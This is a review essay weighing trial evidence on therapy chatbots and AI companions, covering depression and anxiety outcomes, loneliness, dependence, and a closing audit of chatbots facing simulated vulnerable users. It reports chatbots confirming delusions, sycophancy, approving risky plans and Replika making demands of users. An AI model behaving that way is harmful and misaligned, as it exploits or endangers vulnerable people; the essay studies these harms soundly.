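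Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions among Therabot users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These figures include any improvement the users would have had without the chatbot. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* reports effect sizes from 0.63 to 0.90. Human therapy for depression has an effect size of 0.95 against a waiting list, so Therabot comes fairly close. Heinz and colleagues want the next trial to use an active control.

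The company Limbic chose a harder comparison for its app, Limbic Care. It randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either the app or a PDF workbook for six weeks. Both contained the same CBT lessons and exercises, but the app taught them through conversation, could also chat freely, and recommended exercises suited to the user's problem. About 83% of each group answered the final survey.

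| | App | Workbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total time spent | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Fall in depression score (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | 2.97 | 2.81 |
| Fall in anxiety score (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | 2.70 | 3.46 |

The two groups improved at about the same rate, although people spent nearly four times as long with the app. The app group should have improved more if therapy works through the relationship, since the app responds to people and a document doesn't, or if it works through techniques, since its members spent more time on exercises. Most likely, neither product caused much of the improvement. Sixteen minutes of reading over six weeks is unlikely to treat depression. The company had also recruited people whose symptom scores were high at the time, and high scores tend to fall without treatment. The trial had no untreated group to show how much scores would have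 fallen anyway.

Limbic's researchers highlighted the "guided sessions", in which the app asks questions to work out what keeps a problem going and then picks an exercise to match. Anxiety fell faster among people who completed more of these sessions. This would support the technique view, but only 30% of users completed any, and they chose to do so. Compared with people who had read a reasonable amount of the workbook, these users had an advantage in everyday functioning but not in depression or anxiety.

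In the largest of the four trials, Shoshani and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Kai users did better than students on the waiting list by 2.15 points for anxiety and 1.99 for depression, and better than those in group therapy by 2.17 points for anxiety. Post-traumatic symptoms did not differ between the groups.

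Beating group therapy sounds like a victory over human therapists, but the average anxiety scores make it less impressive. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, report them for a slightly smaller group of 977 students:

| Average anxiety score (GAD-7) | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
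| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

Anxiety fell by less than one point among Kai's users. More than half of their advantage over the other students arose because those students became more anxious. Students in group therapy became as anxious as those on the waiting list, even though they attended 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average and 91% of them called the sessions helpful. Group therapy did reduce depression compared with the waiting list, but it had no measurable effect on anxiety, so comparing Kai with it on anxiety was like comparing Kai with a second waiting list.

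Among students who started with anxiety in the clinical range, 56.5% of Kai's users had left that range after 12 weeks, compared with 7.3% of those on the waiting list. The waiting-list figure is strangely low, because scores fluctuate and we would expect more students to drop below the threshold without any help. On the same waiting list, 54% of the students who started above the threshold for post-traumatic stress dropped below it. The low figure for anxiety made Kai look better by comparison. Kai's advantage over the waiting list persisted three months later, but by then only 64% of the students were still answering the questionnaires.

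The fourth study had no control group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 American adults who used Ash, an app from Slingshot AI. Over ten weeks, their depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and their anxiety by 0.79. About 48% were classed as non-responders, 42% as gradual improvers and 10% as fast improvers.

These falls include natural recovery, so the fair comparison is with the improvement within each arm of the depression trials that Cuijpers and colleagues analysed in 2024, which was about 1.5 standard deviations in therapy and 0.64 in usual care. Ash's users improved by an amount between the two. Even this probably overstates the app's benefit, because the researchers included only people who had filled in at least one later questionnaire, which excluded anyone who gave up in the first days. Of the 305 users,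 218 supplied scores at six weeks. Only five of those had deteriorated on the depression scale, but people who felt worse may have stopped answering.

People connected with the developer worked on all four studies, so researcher allegiance may have affected the results, as it can in psychotherapy trials. Limbic deserves some credit for publishing a comparison in which its app improved symptoms no more than a PDF did.

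### Therapy chatbot against general assistant

The relationship view predicts about the same benefit from both if users find them equally warm and credible. The technique view predicts that the therapy chatbot will do better, by an effect size of perhaps 0.2.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused brief therapy, with ChatGPT. Each ChatMind session first identifies the user's problem and hopes, then guides the user towards a solution or a first small step. One group had nine of these sessions over three weeks. A second group had nine conversations with ChatGPT, with instructions to treat it as a therapy chatbot and talk about whatever was bothering them. A third group did neither.

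*Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 501 Mandarin-speaking adults who had at least mild depression or anxiety. Nancy runs on PsyLLM, a language model specialised for psychological counselling. For 28 days, participants either used Nancy, ChatGPT or an e-book about mental health, or stayed on a waiting list.

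| Effect size | ChatMind trial | Nancy trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy chatbot against ChatGPT, depression | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Therapy chatbot against ChatGPT, anxiety | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Therapy chatbot against no treatment or waiting list, depression | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT against no treatment or waiting list, depression | 0.44 | about 0.17 |

(The last figure is a subtraction. Nancy's users ended 2.95 points below the waiting list on the PHQ-9 and 2.13 points below ChatGPT's users, which leaves ChatGPT about 0.8 points better than the waiting list.)

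The ChatMind trial was far too small to support either the relationship view or the technique view, although it seems to favour the first and the Nancy trial seems to favour the second. It analysed 44 people with ChatMind, 60 with ChatGPT and 43 controls, and its sample size was calculated to detect a very large effect of 1.24. The confidence interval for the difference in depression runs from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's, so the result is compatible with an advantage of 0.2 for ChatMind or with no advantage. Kuta treats the trial as a pilot and asks for larger samples.

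Many participants also dropped out. The paper's text implies that 92 of the 147 people completed the final questionnaire, but its table of participants lists only 71. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and its fixed format became repetitive. Among people who completed the programme, ChatGPT users improved very slightly more than ChatMind users. ChatGPT's benefit over no treatment appeared on only one of the two depression questionnaires.

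The two trials also disagree less than they appear to in the table. Judging from their confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between their results (0.03 and 0.44) about one time in eight if the true difference were the same in both. Their average, weighted toward the more precise trial, is an advantage of about 0.29 for the therapy chatbots (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.55). This estimate is rough, since it combines only two studies of different products in different languages, but it is closer to what the technique view predicts than to zero.

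A second result from the Nancy trial supports the technique view. Users rated Nancy and ChatGPT as almost equally empathic (35.5 against 34.9, not a significant difference), so perceived empathy can't explain why Nancy's users ended up less depressed. Nancy's users talked slightly more on the days they used it, with a median of about 17 turns against 16 for ChatGPT, but one extra turn is unlikely to explain the difference in depression.

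The e-book comparison is a problem because people who received the e-book scored 5.81 points higher on the depression scale at the end than Nancy's users, and therefore nearly three points higher than people who received nothing. That is more than half a standard deviation, and too large a difference to attribute to chance. Reading about depression could conceivably make people notice more symptoms, but in other trials people on a waiting list usually do worst. The e-book group may instead have been disappointed to join a trial of a new counselling chatbot and receive a document, and may have reported worse moods as a result.

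If disappointment can move scores by three points, it could also account for the two-point difference between Nancy and ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a familiar product, and a participant who had hoped for a specialised counsellor might regard it as second best. Zhu and colleagues list empathy, mood and use among their outcomes, but not how much help participants expected. Supporters of the relationship view could therefore attribute Nancy's advantage to participants' hopes of being helped.

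Recruitment for the ChatMind trial should have had a similar effect. The only incentive was access to ChatMind, which the other two groups received after the three weeks, and some participants came through a wellbeing app from ChatMind's parent company. Kuta also predicted that ChatMind would do best. All of this should have favoured ChatMind, so the trial's failure to find an advantage is a little more informative than its sample size suggests. But telling people to treat ChatGPT as a therapist may have raised their expectations of it.

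Participants in these trials always know whether they are talking to a chatbot or reading an e-book, so researchers can't hide the treatment as they would with a pill. Researchers could at least ask participants beforehand how much they expect to improve. They could also give both groups the same app under the same name, with different instructions to its model. Hull and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.28 for the placebo effect of digital interventions. If it applies here, more than half of ChatGPT's 0.44 advantage over no treatment could come from the expectation of being helped. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan to review how such trials choose their placebos and controls.

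Neither trial isolated the effect of technique, either. GPT-4o, the model behind most of the ChatGPT conversations in Kuta's trial, could easily have suggested a walk or questioned a gloomy interpretation when someone asked it to act as a therapist. If it did, both groups received techniques, and the technique view would predict similar results. Nancy differs from ChatGPT in its model and its training, and either difference could have helped. For example, Nancy might be better at timing a question, which proponents of the relationship view would count as interpersonal skill.

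The models used in these trials limit what we can conclude about today's assistants. Participants in the ChatMind trial used the free version of ChatGPT between November 2024 and February 2025, which switched them to a smaller model when they reached their message limit. The Nancy trial probably used a newer ChatGPT, since its registration number is from 2026, but ChatGPT's advantage over the untreated group was smaller there. Both estimates are too uncertain to show that newer models help less, though there is no sign in these trials that they help more.

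An older comparison found a result in the opposite direction from Nancy's. Two British trials compared MYLO, a rule-based program that asks questions to help students think a problem through, with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled the two trials. Students who used MYLO ended up slightly more depressed than those who used ELIZA, by 0.17, but the confidence interval runs from 0.58 in MYLO's favour to 0.91 in ELIZA's. This estimate is too imprecise to count against therapeutic techniques, but ELIZA, the best-known program with no therapeutic plan, has not yet done clearly worse than a program that has one.

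These trials slightly support the technique view, because the larger one found an advantage for the therapy chatbot even though perceived empathy was equal. However, the strange result for the e-book is a good reason not to rely on that finding. The prediction that general assistants do just as well held up only in a trial that had little chance of refuting it.

### Pooled effects and what they depend on

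Meta-analyses of chatbot trials give rather different averages, partly because they combine different programs and controls. In this table, positive numbers favour the chatbot:

| Meta-analysis | Compared with | Depression | Anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative chatbots, 14 trials | Mixture | 0.49 | 0.43 (not significant) |
| Chatbots for students, 3 or 4 comparisons | Waiting list or low-intensity help | 0.41 | 0.44 |
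| Chatbots for students, 2 comparisons | Another chatbot | −0.17 (not significant) | −0.19 (not significant) |
| CBT chatbots, 10 trials | Books, usual care or waiting list | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| AI chatbots, 18 trials | Mixture | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The first row comes from *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the only one of these meta-analyses restricted to trials of chatbots that generate at least some of their own replies. The average effect across all symptoms was 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59, which barely excludes zero. The true effect in a new trial could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.85 to 1.67, a range so wide that the average is a poor guide to a particular chatbot's effect.

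Zhang and colleagues rated none of the 14 trials as having a low risk of bias. Nine raised some concerns and five were at high risk. They estimated that statistically significant results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to appear in their data. Correcting for this would normally shrink the average effect, but in their model it rose from 0.41 to 0.54, which suggests that 14 trials are too few for the correction to work properly. Effects were about 0.2 larger against passive controls, such as waiting lists, than against active ones, which is the usual pattern, but the difference was not significant.

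Across the 14 trials, chatbots meant mainly for company and emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, while "task-oriented" ones had practically none (0.01). This gives only limited support to the relationship view, because the task-oriented category covers more than therapy exercises. The trials include one of ChatGPT answering patients' questions before knee surgery and another of chatbots in an English-speaking course. Even if explaining a knee operation doesn't relieve anxiety, exposure or behavioural activation still might. The two averages also come from different trials with different participants, since nobody randomly assigned people to a sociable or a task-oriented version of the same program.

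Shao and colleagues reported results separately for each type of control, which makes them easier to interpret. Compared with a waiting list or low-intensity help, chatbots had effects of about 0.4 on both depression and anxiety. Both estimates include the Kai trial, which is much larger than the others, so its unusual control group affects them too. Shao and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low, and the certainty of the comparisons with another chatbot as very low.

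The newest meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. Eight of the trials tested the oldest type of chatbot, which selects from prepared replies. Overall, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 but had no effect on anxiety. That differs sharply from the Kai result and from human CBT, which doctors commonly recommend for anxiety. Five of the ten trials used a book or e-book as the control. People given a book may have felt let down, as the e-book group in the Nancy trial may have, which would make those comparisons less demanding than they look.

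Earlier estimates varied just as much. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises the meta-analysis of 18 trials shown in the last row of the table. Another meta-analysis, of 15 trials, found effect sizes between 0.6 and 0.7 for depression and distress.

Most of these trials were short. The studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed lasted under four weeks on average, and only seven of the 44 effects in their meta-analysis came from trials with a follow-up. The ten CBT trials lasted between one and 16 weeks, and four of them followed people for one to three months afterwards. Nobody has shown whether people benefit more from using a chatbot for longer. Shao and colleagues considered their trials too few to test this, and duration varies together with the type of program and the country, which makes its effect hard to separate from theirs. Depression often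 returns, and the available trials can't rule out that a treatment that lowers scores for a month has little value a year later.

### How chatbots compare with older treatments

A cautious estimate of therapy chatbots' effect size for depression is 0.3 to 0.5 against weak controls. Self-guided internet CBT had an effect size of 0.27 against a mix of waiting lists and usual care, and supportive therapy with a human listener had one of 0.53 against control groups. Chatbots therefore seem to help more than software that can't converse, but less than a person who only listens.

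This ranking is fragile because the three estimates come from trials of different quality. Stricter analysis roughly halved the estimated effect of human therapy for depression in Western countries. If the chatbot estimates shrank by the same proportion, they would fall to about 0.15 to 0.25, no higher than the uncorrected figure for internet CBT.

The Limbic trial is the more direct test of what conversation adds to written exercises, since both groups had the same material. The chatbot group used it more but got no more relief. People might still prefer a chatbot, which is an advantage if it gets them to use a treatment they would otherwise ignore.

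Whether the benefit is large enough to matter depends on the threshold used. Kuta cites 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 as the smallest difference that patients would commonly notice. ChatMind's advantage over no treatment was 2.7 points, Nancy's over the waiting list was 2.95 and Kai's was 1.99, all below that threshold. All three would meet the threshold that Cuijpers's group uses for depression, an effect size of 0.24. It is similarly uncertain whether the benefit of human therapy is large enough to matter, since its fully corrected effect is only slightly above 0.24.

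Even a small effect could be worthwhile for people who would otherwise get no help. Nicholas Jacobson, quoted by Dartmouth, estimates that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Most of those patients can't choose between a chatbot and a therapist, so the relevant results for them are from trials that compared chatbots with waiting lists.

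### Whom the trials left out

Most trials screened out the people for whom a mistake would be most dangerous:

- The Limbic trial excluded people who reported a risk of harming themselves or others, heavy drinkers, frequent drug users and anyone already in therapy.
- The Kai trial excluded students with a severe psychiatric disorder and those already in psychotherapy.
- The Ash study excluded people with a psychotic disorder, a severe alcohol or drug problem, or active suicidal thoughts.
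- The ChatMind trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and did not require participants to have any symptoms.

None of these results apply to people who are suicidal, manic or losing touch with reality, and they provide little evidence about people who use a chatbot alongside a therapist. The participants were mostly young or middle-aged adults. Of the 26 studies in the review by Zhang and colleagues, one included only adolescents and three included only older people. Twenty of the 26 recruited people outside clinical settings. Most participants in the Kai trial scored below the clinical threshold for both depression and anxiety when they started.

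People who join a chatbot trial are also likely to be comfortable with using a chatbot. Participants in the ChatMind trial had very favourable attitudes towards AI at the start, and those with more favourable attitudes were more likely to stay until the end. People who dislike confiding in software would probably benefit less, and would seldom be included in these results.

A general assistant is open to everyone the trials turned away. It doesn't screen users for psychosis or drinking before the first conversation, and people can start using it during a crisis. Trial participants also had human oversight that most ChatGPT users lack. Clinicians reviewed the messages that Kai's software flagged as signs of acute distress, and staff stepped in during the Therabot trial. The Therabot researchers warn that generative chatbots can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees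 the chatbots.

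## What is known about loneliness, dependence and worsening among users

Most people who confide in AI do so without the screening or supervision of a clinical trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of that third, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT and 5% an app designed for companionship.

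The harm view predicts that a minority of people who talk to AI for emotional support will get worse, and that neither average scores nor users' own opinions will reveal it. But some experiments suggest that these conversations also make people less lonely.

### A companion, a stranger and a word game

Talking with an AI companion probably relieves loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a series of studies in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that these conversations helped about as much as interacting with another person. Reviews of companion apps also suggested that they relieve loneliness, though reviewers are unlikely to be typical of everyone who tried the apps. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas, one of the researchers, still thinks that chatbots aimed at elderly people or young men, two of the loneliest groups, would need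 careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

It is less clear that repeated relief leads to lasting change. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested this with 296 students in their first semester, when many people are lonely. Each day for two weeks, some students texted a first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", an AI designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

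Students felt less bad after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, so the trial doesn't contradict the evidence of short-term relief. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but it didn't reduce loneliness the most, which suggests that sounding empathic isn't enough to reduce loneliness.

Li suggests that people also need to give support, because being useful to someone makes them feel that they matter. Students were more likely to respond in kind when talking to a person. A simpler explanation is that another first-year student could become an actual friend, and students with a human partner were the most likely to keep texting after the study. Either way, the result fits the "real relationship" in Wampold's model, which a program can't easily provide. Sam's users did not become lonelier, so the result isn't evidence of harm. Dunn also points out that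 students have plenty of people to meet, and that a companion might do more for an isolated elderly person.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found neither benefit nor harm. It assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering things like belonging to a community) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

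After a week, people with Replika agreed more strongly than those without it that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The gap was similar after two weeks and gone after three. Perhaps Replika made people want company without satisfying that want, but this was one of many comparisons and the difference didn't last.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their social lives, but their social health scores were unrelated to how humanlike they found it. Similarly, most participants in trials of debriefing after accidents considered it helpful, although the trials found no benefit.

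### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of how a general assistant affects its users. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, some received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and others received a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped technology.

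Random assignment therefore determined the version and the topic, but people decided for themselves how long to talk. The study produced two kinds of result that look alike in a table:

| | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal instead of open topics | More time per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned at random | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loneliness | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
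| Problematic use | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

(A negative number means a better outcome. The figures are regression coefficients that take into account how people scored at the start.)

All of these numbers are very small for scales that are several points wide. Even the randomised ones need some caution, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time people spent talking. The engaging voice led people to talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so the adjustment removes part of any effect the voice had. A later review by Diel and colleagues reports that the trial found no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

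Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, and people spent less time with others. The study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

Press coverage and later papers have mostly repeated the correlation in the last column, that people who talked for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This correlation could easily arise without the chatbot doing any harm. For example, a woman whose closest friend moves abroad in the second week of the study may be lonelier by the end of the month, and may also have talked to ChatGPT for longer because she has nobody to ring. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start wouldn't remove this problem, because her friend left after that. If enough participants have similar experiences, heavy use will predict loneliness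 even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone or cheers them up a little.

Researchers could test the effect of the amount of use by assigning that too, for example five minutes a day for some people and an hour for others. Participants in this study averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Its "heavy users" would be light users of a companion app, so the study can't rule out harm from heavier use.

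### Following users for a year

Longer surveys can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and the results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

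Dunn leans towards the first result, saying in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that turning to AI for companionship may make people lonelier. She could be right, because a single question about how someone feels can pick up changes that a stable scale misses, though it can also pick up a bad week. Even if chatbot use comes before reported loneliness, that doesn't show it caused the loneliness, since a man whose marriage is failing may start talking to a chatbot months before he would call himself isolated.

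Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and personas that other users have made. They surveyed 1,182 people, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the platform intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and came to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. This continued use was associated with lower wellbeing.

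The proposed explanation is that time with the companion displaces time with people. The figures give this modest support. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing, which is too small to notice. Zhang and colleagues write that lower in-person contact mainly explained the link between use and wellbeing, but the unexplained part of the link is larger, at 0.06 standard deviations, although it fell short of statistical significance. They also measured contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so people may have felt low before they started seeing others less.

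An earlier survey from the same laboratory, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), suggests that people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions may be most at risk. Their wellbeing was lower, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Wampold expects human contact to be most healing for these people. They are also the most likely to have low wellbeing before they start using a companion.

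The displacement of time with friends by time with an AI has no real counterpart in the research on harm from therapy, because one hour a week with a therapist doesn't replace seeing friends. It is more like the cycle of withdrawal that behavioural activation is designed to break.

### A model that tries to be your friend

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing whether warmth from a chatbot benefits people. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting this direction in different amounts. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The 2,028 adults from the survey each talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes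 every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to talk about either personal and emotional matters or British politics.

Here is how people with the warmer versions compared with people who had the colder ones:

| Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the AI was, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
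| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | 0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

(The points are out of 100.)

This trial randomly assigned how warm the helper was, which research on human psychotherapy has never managed to do. The warmer versions made people feel better understood, but their emotional health did not change. The confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a trivial average benefit or harm. People's mood rose 2.5 points more after talking to a warm model, but this small advantage shrank over the month.

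That counts somewhat against the idea that feeling understood is enough to make people better. But the participants were ordinary adults, many of whom presumably had little to recover from, and nobody gave them an explanation of a problem or a plan for dealing with it, both of which are necessary under the contextual model. A trial in which an AI model offered depressed people some treatment could turn out differently.

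The topic of conversation had more effect than the warmth. People who discussed emotional subjects for the month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Personal prompts also made people slightly lonelier in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Of the mechanisms known from human relationships, co-rumination (dwelling on problems together) fits best, but not perfectly, because reflecting on what you are grateful for is not dwelling on problems.

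Calling this harm may also be wrong. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one conversation and then nothing for a month. Compared with that group, people in the first trial who talked about their feelings every weekday were no worse off (a difference of 0.01), while those who talked about politics were better off by 0.09. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for the second figure, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers may be a misprint. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, but if the comparison is fair, the emotional conversations had no effect, and it is unclear why the political ones helped.

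### Wanting it more and liking it less

People can come to want something they enjoy less and less, as some smokers do. To look for this pattern, Kirk and colleagues tracked how sad each participant felt when conversations ended and how much they liked the AI. In 23% of people, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. The pattern appeared in roughly 25% of people who used a warm model and 21% of those who used a cold one, or about one more person for every 23 who used the warm model. When people also talked about emotional subjects, there was about one more for every 11.

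I would read these numbers cautiously, because anyone's ratings drift up or down over four weeks. If we sort people by whether two unrelated ratings rose or fell, about a quarter will land in each of the four groups by chance, so 23% doesn't mean nearly a quarter of users were becoming dependent. The difference between the warm and cold models is better evidence, because chance would affect both equally. Even so, the "harm" in this calculation is a pattern of ratings, and nobody's health got measurably worse because of it. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

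People became most attached to a moderately warm model, set at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and liked the most effusive version less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28. General assistants were therefore already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment, even though they weren't marketed as companions.

Other evidence suggests that most people don't become dependent on chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the Replika trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. In the ChatGPT study, emotional dependence after the first week averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. But both studies assigned people a chatbot they hadn't sought out. People who choose to install a companion app, for example after a divorce, may respond differently.

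Surveys of people who chose to use chatbots give much higher figures. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, cite one in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. They explain that such a number means little because researchers have usually adapted their questionnaires from ones about smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked the results against a clinician's judgement. Some of the scales also mix practical reliance with emotional attachment, so a programmer who would struggle to work without ChatGPT and a widower who says goodnight to it could get similar scores.

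Of the 36 papers on dependence in the review, 19 measured everything at a single point in time. One of the others surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The adolescents seem to have been using chatbots to escape from how they felt. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if dependence caused anxiety or depression, though two surveys can't rule out a slower effect.

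Dependence on the helper is a known, though apparently rare, side effect of human therapy, and a therapist can plan for it by agreeing on an end date. AI companions add two complications. First, the company may end the service without warning. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate the same character on another service. The nearest equivalent in therapy is a therapist who suddenly dies or closes the practice. Second, users of Replika have described it as expressing intense needs and making demands of them. A therapist who did that would be exploiting the client, so this should be compared to malpractice rather than to a side effect of good treatment.

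### Twenty-two harms and no rates

The review by Diel and colleagues is the broadest survey of this research so far. Pim Cuijpers, whose depression database supplied much of the evidence on human therapy, is one of its authors. They found 119 papers on how chatbots based on large language models might damage mental health:

| Subject | Papers | Mostly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms in general | 32 | Theory and opinion |
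| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests with invented messages |
| Relying on chatbots to think | 15 | Correlations, interviews and a few experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Correlations |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Theory |

The 22 types of harm listed in the review all come from the first row. They range from worsening suicidal thoughts to having one's data sold, and authors identified them largely by reasoning about what could go wrong. For the psychological harms, the reviewers write that the "occurrence rate and impact on users remain similarly unclear". They found no research on whether a sycophantic chatbot makes anyone's symptoms worse, although many papers warn that it could.

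The review deliberately excluded benefits, included papers that had not been peer reviewed, and did not grade the quality of any paper. It shows which harms concern researchers, but its 119 papers on harm are not evidence that chatbots do more harm than good. Its strongest evidence is about thinking. In a few experiments, people who had handed a task to a chatbot did worse on later tasks. The harms of therapy include no counterpart to this, since clients don't usually ask therapists to do such tasks for them.

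### Agreeing with a delusion

A person who is losing touch with reality may believe that ordinary events contain secret messages. A good clinician avoids both mocking and confirming this belief. The worry about chatbots is that they will confirm it, treat it as established for the rest of the conversation and help the user build on it. The press calls this "AI psychosis".

This is a form of suggestion, which caused the harm in recovered-memory therapy. Those therapists supplied the idea themselves, whereas a chatbot more often endorses an idea the user brings. People with delusions have always been able to find support for them somewhere, but not usually from something that replies patiently all night. Conversations that run through the night can also reduce sleep, and lost sleep is a risk factor for psychosis.

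Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested how readily chatbots make this and similar mistakes. They had a language model play 30 users, one for each combination of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) and six things a user might want, such as reassurance, a special bond with the chatbot, or approval of a risky plan. Each simulated user talked three times to each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model rated every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

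Replies were most worrying when the user was psychotic or manic, and least worrying in obsessive-compulsive disorder. Concern rose as conversations went on. Newer models from the same company were generally safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. The safest was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an average close to 1, and the worst was Grok 4. (Claude models also played the users and did the rating. When the researchers gave both jobs to OpenAI's GPT-5 instead, Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.)

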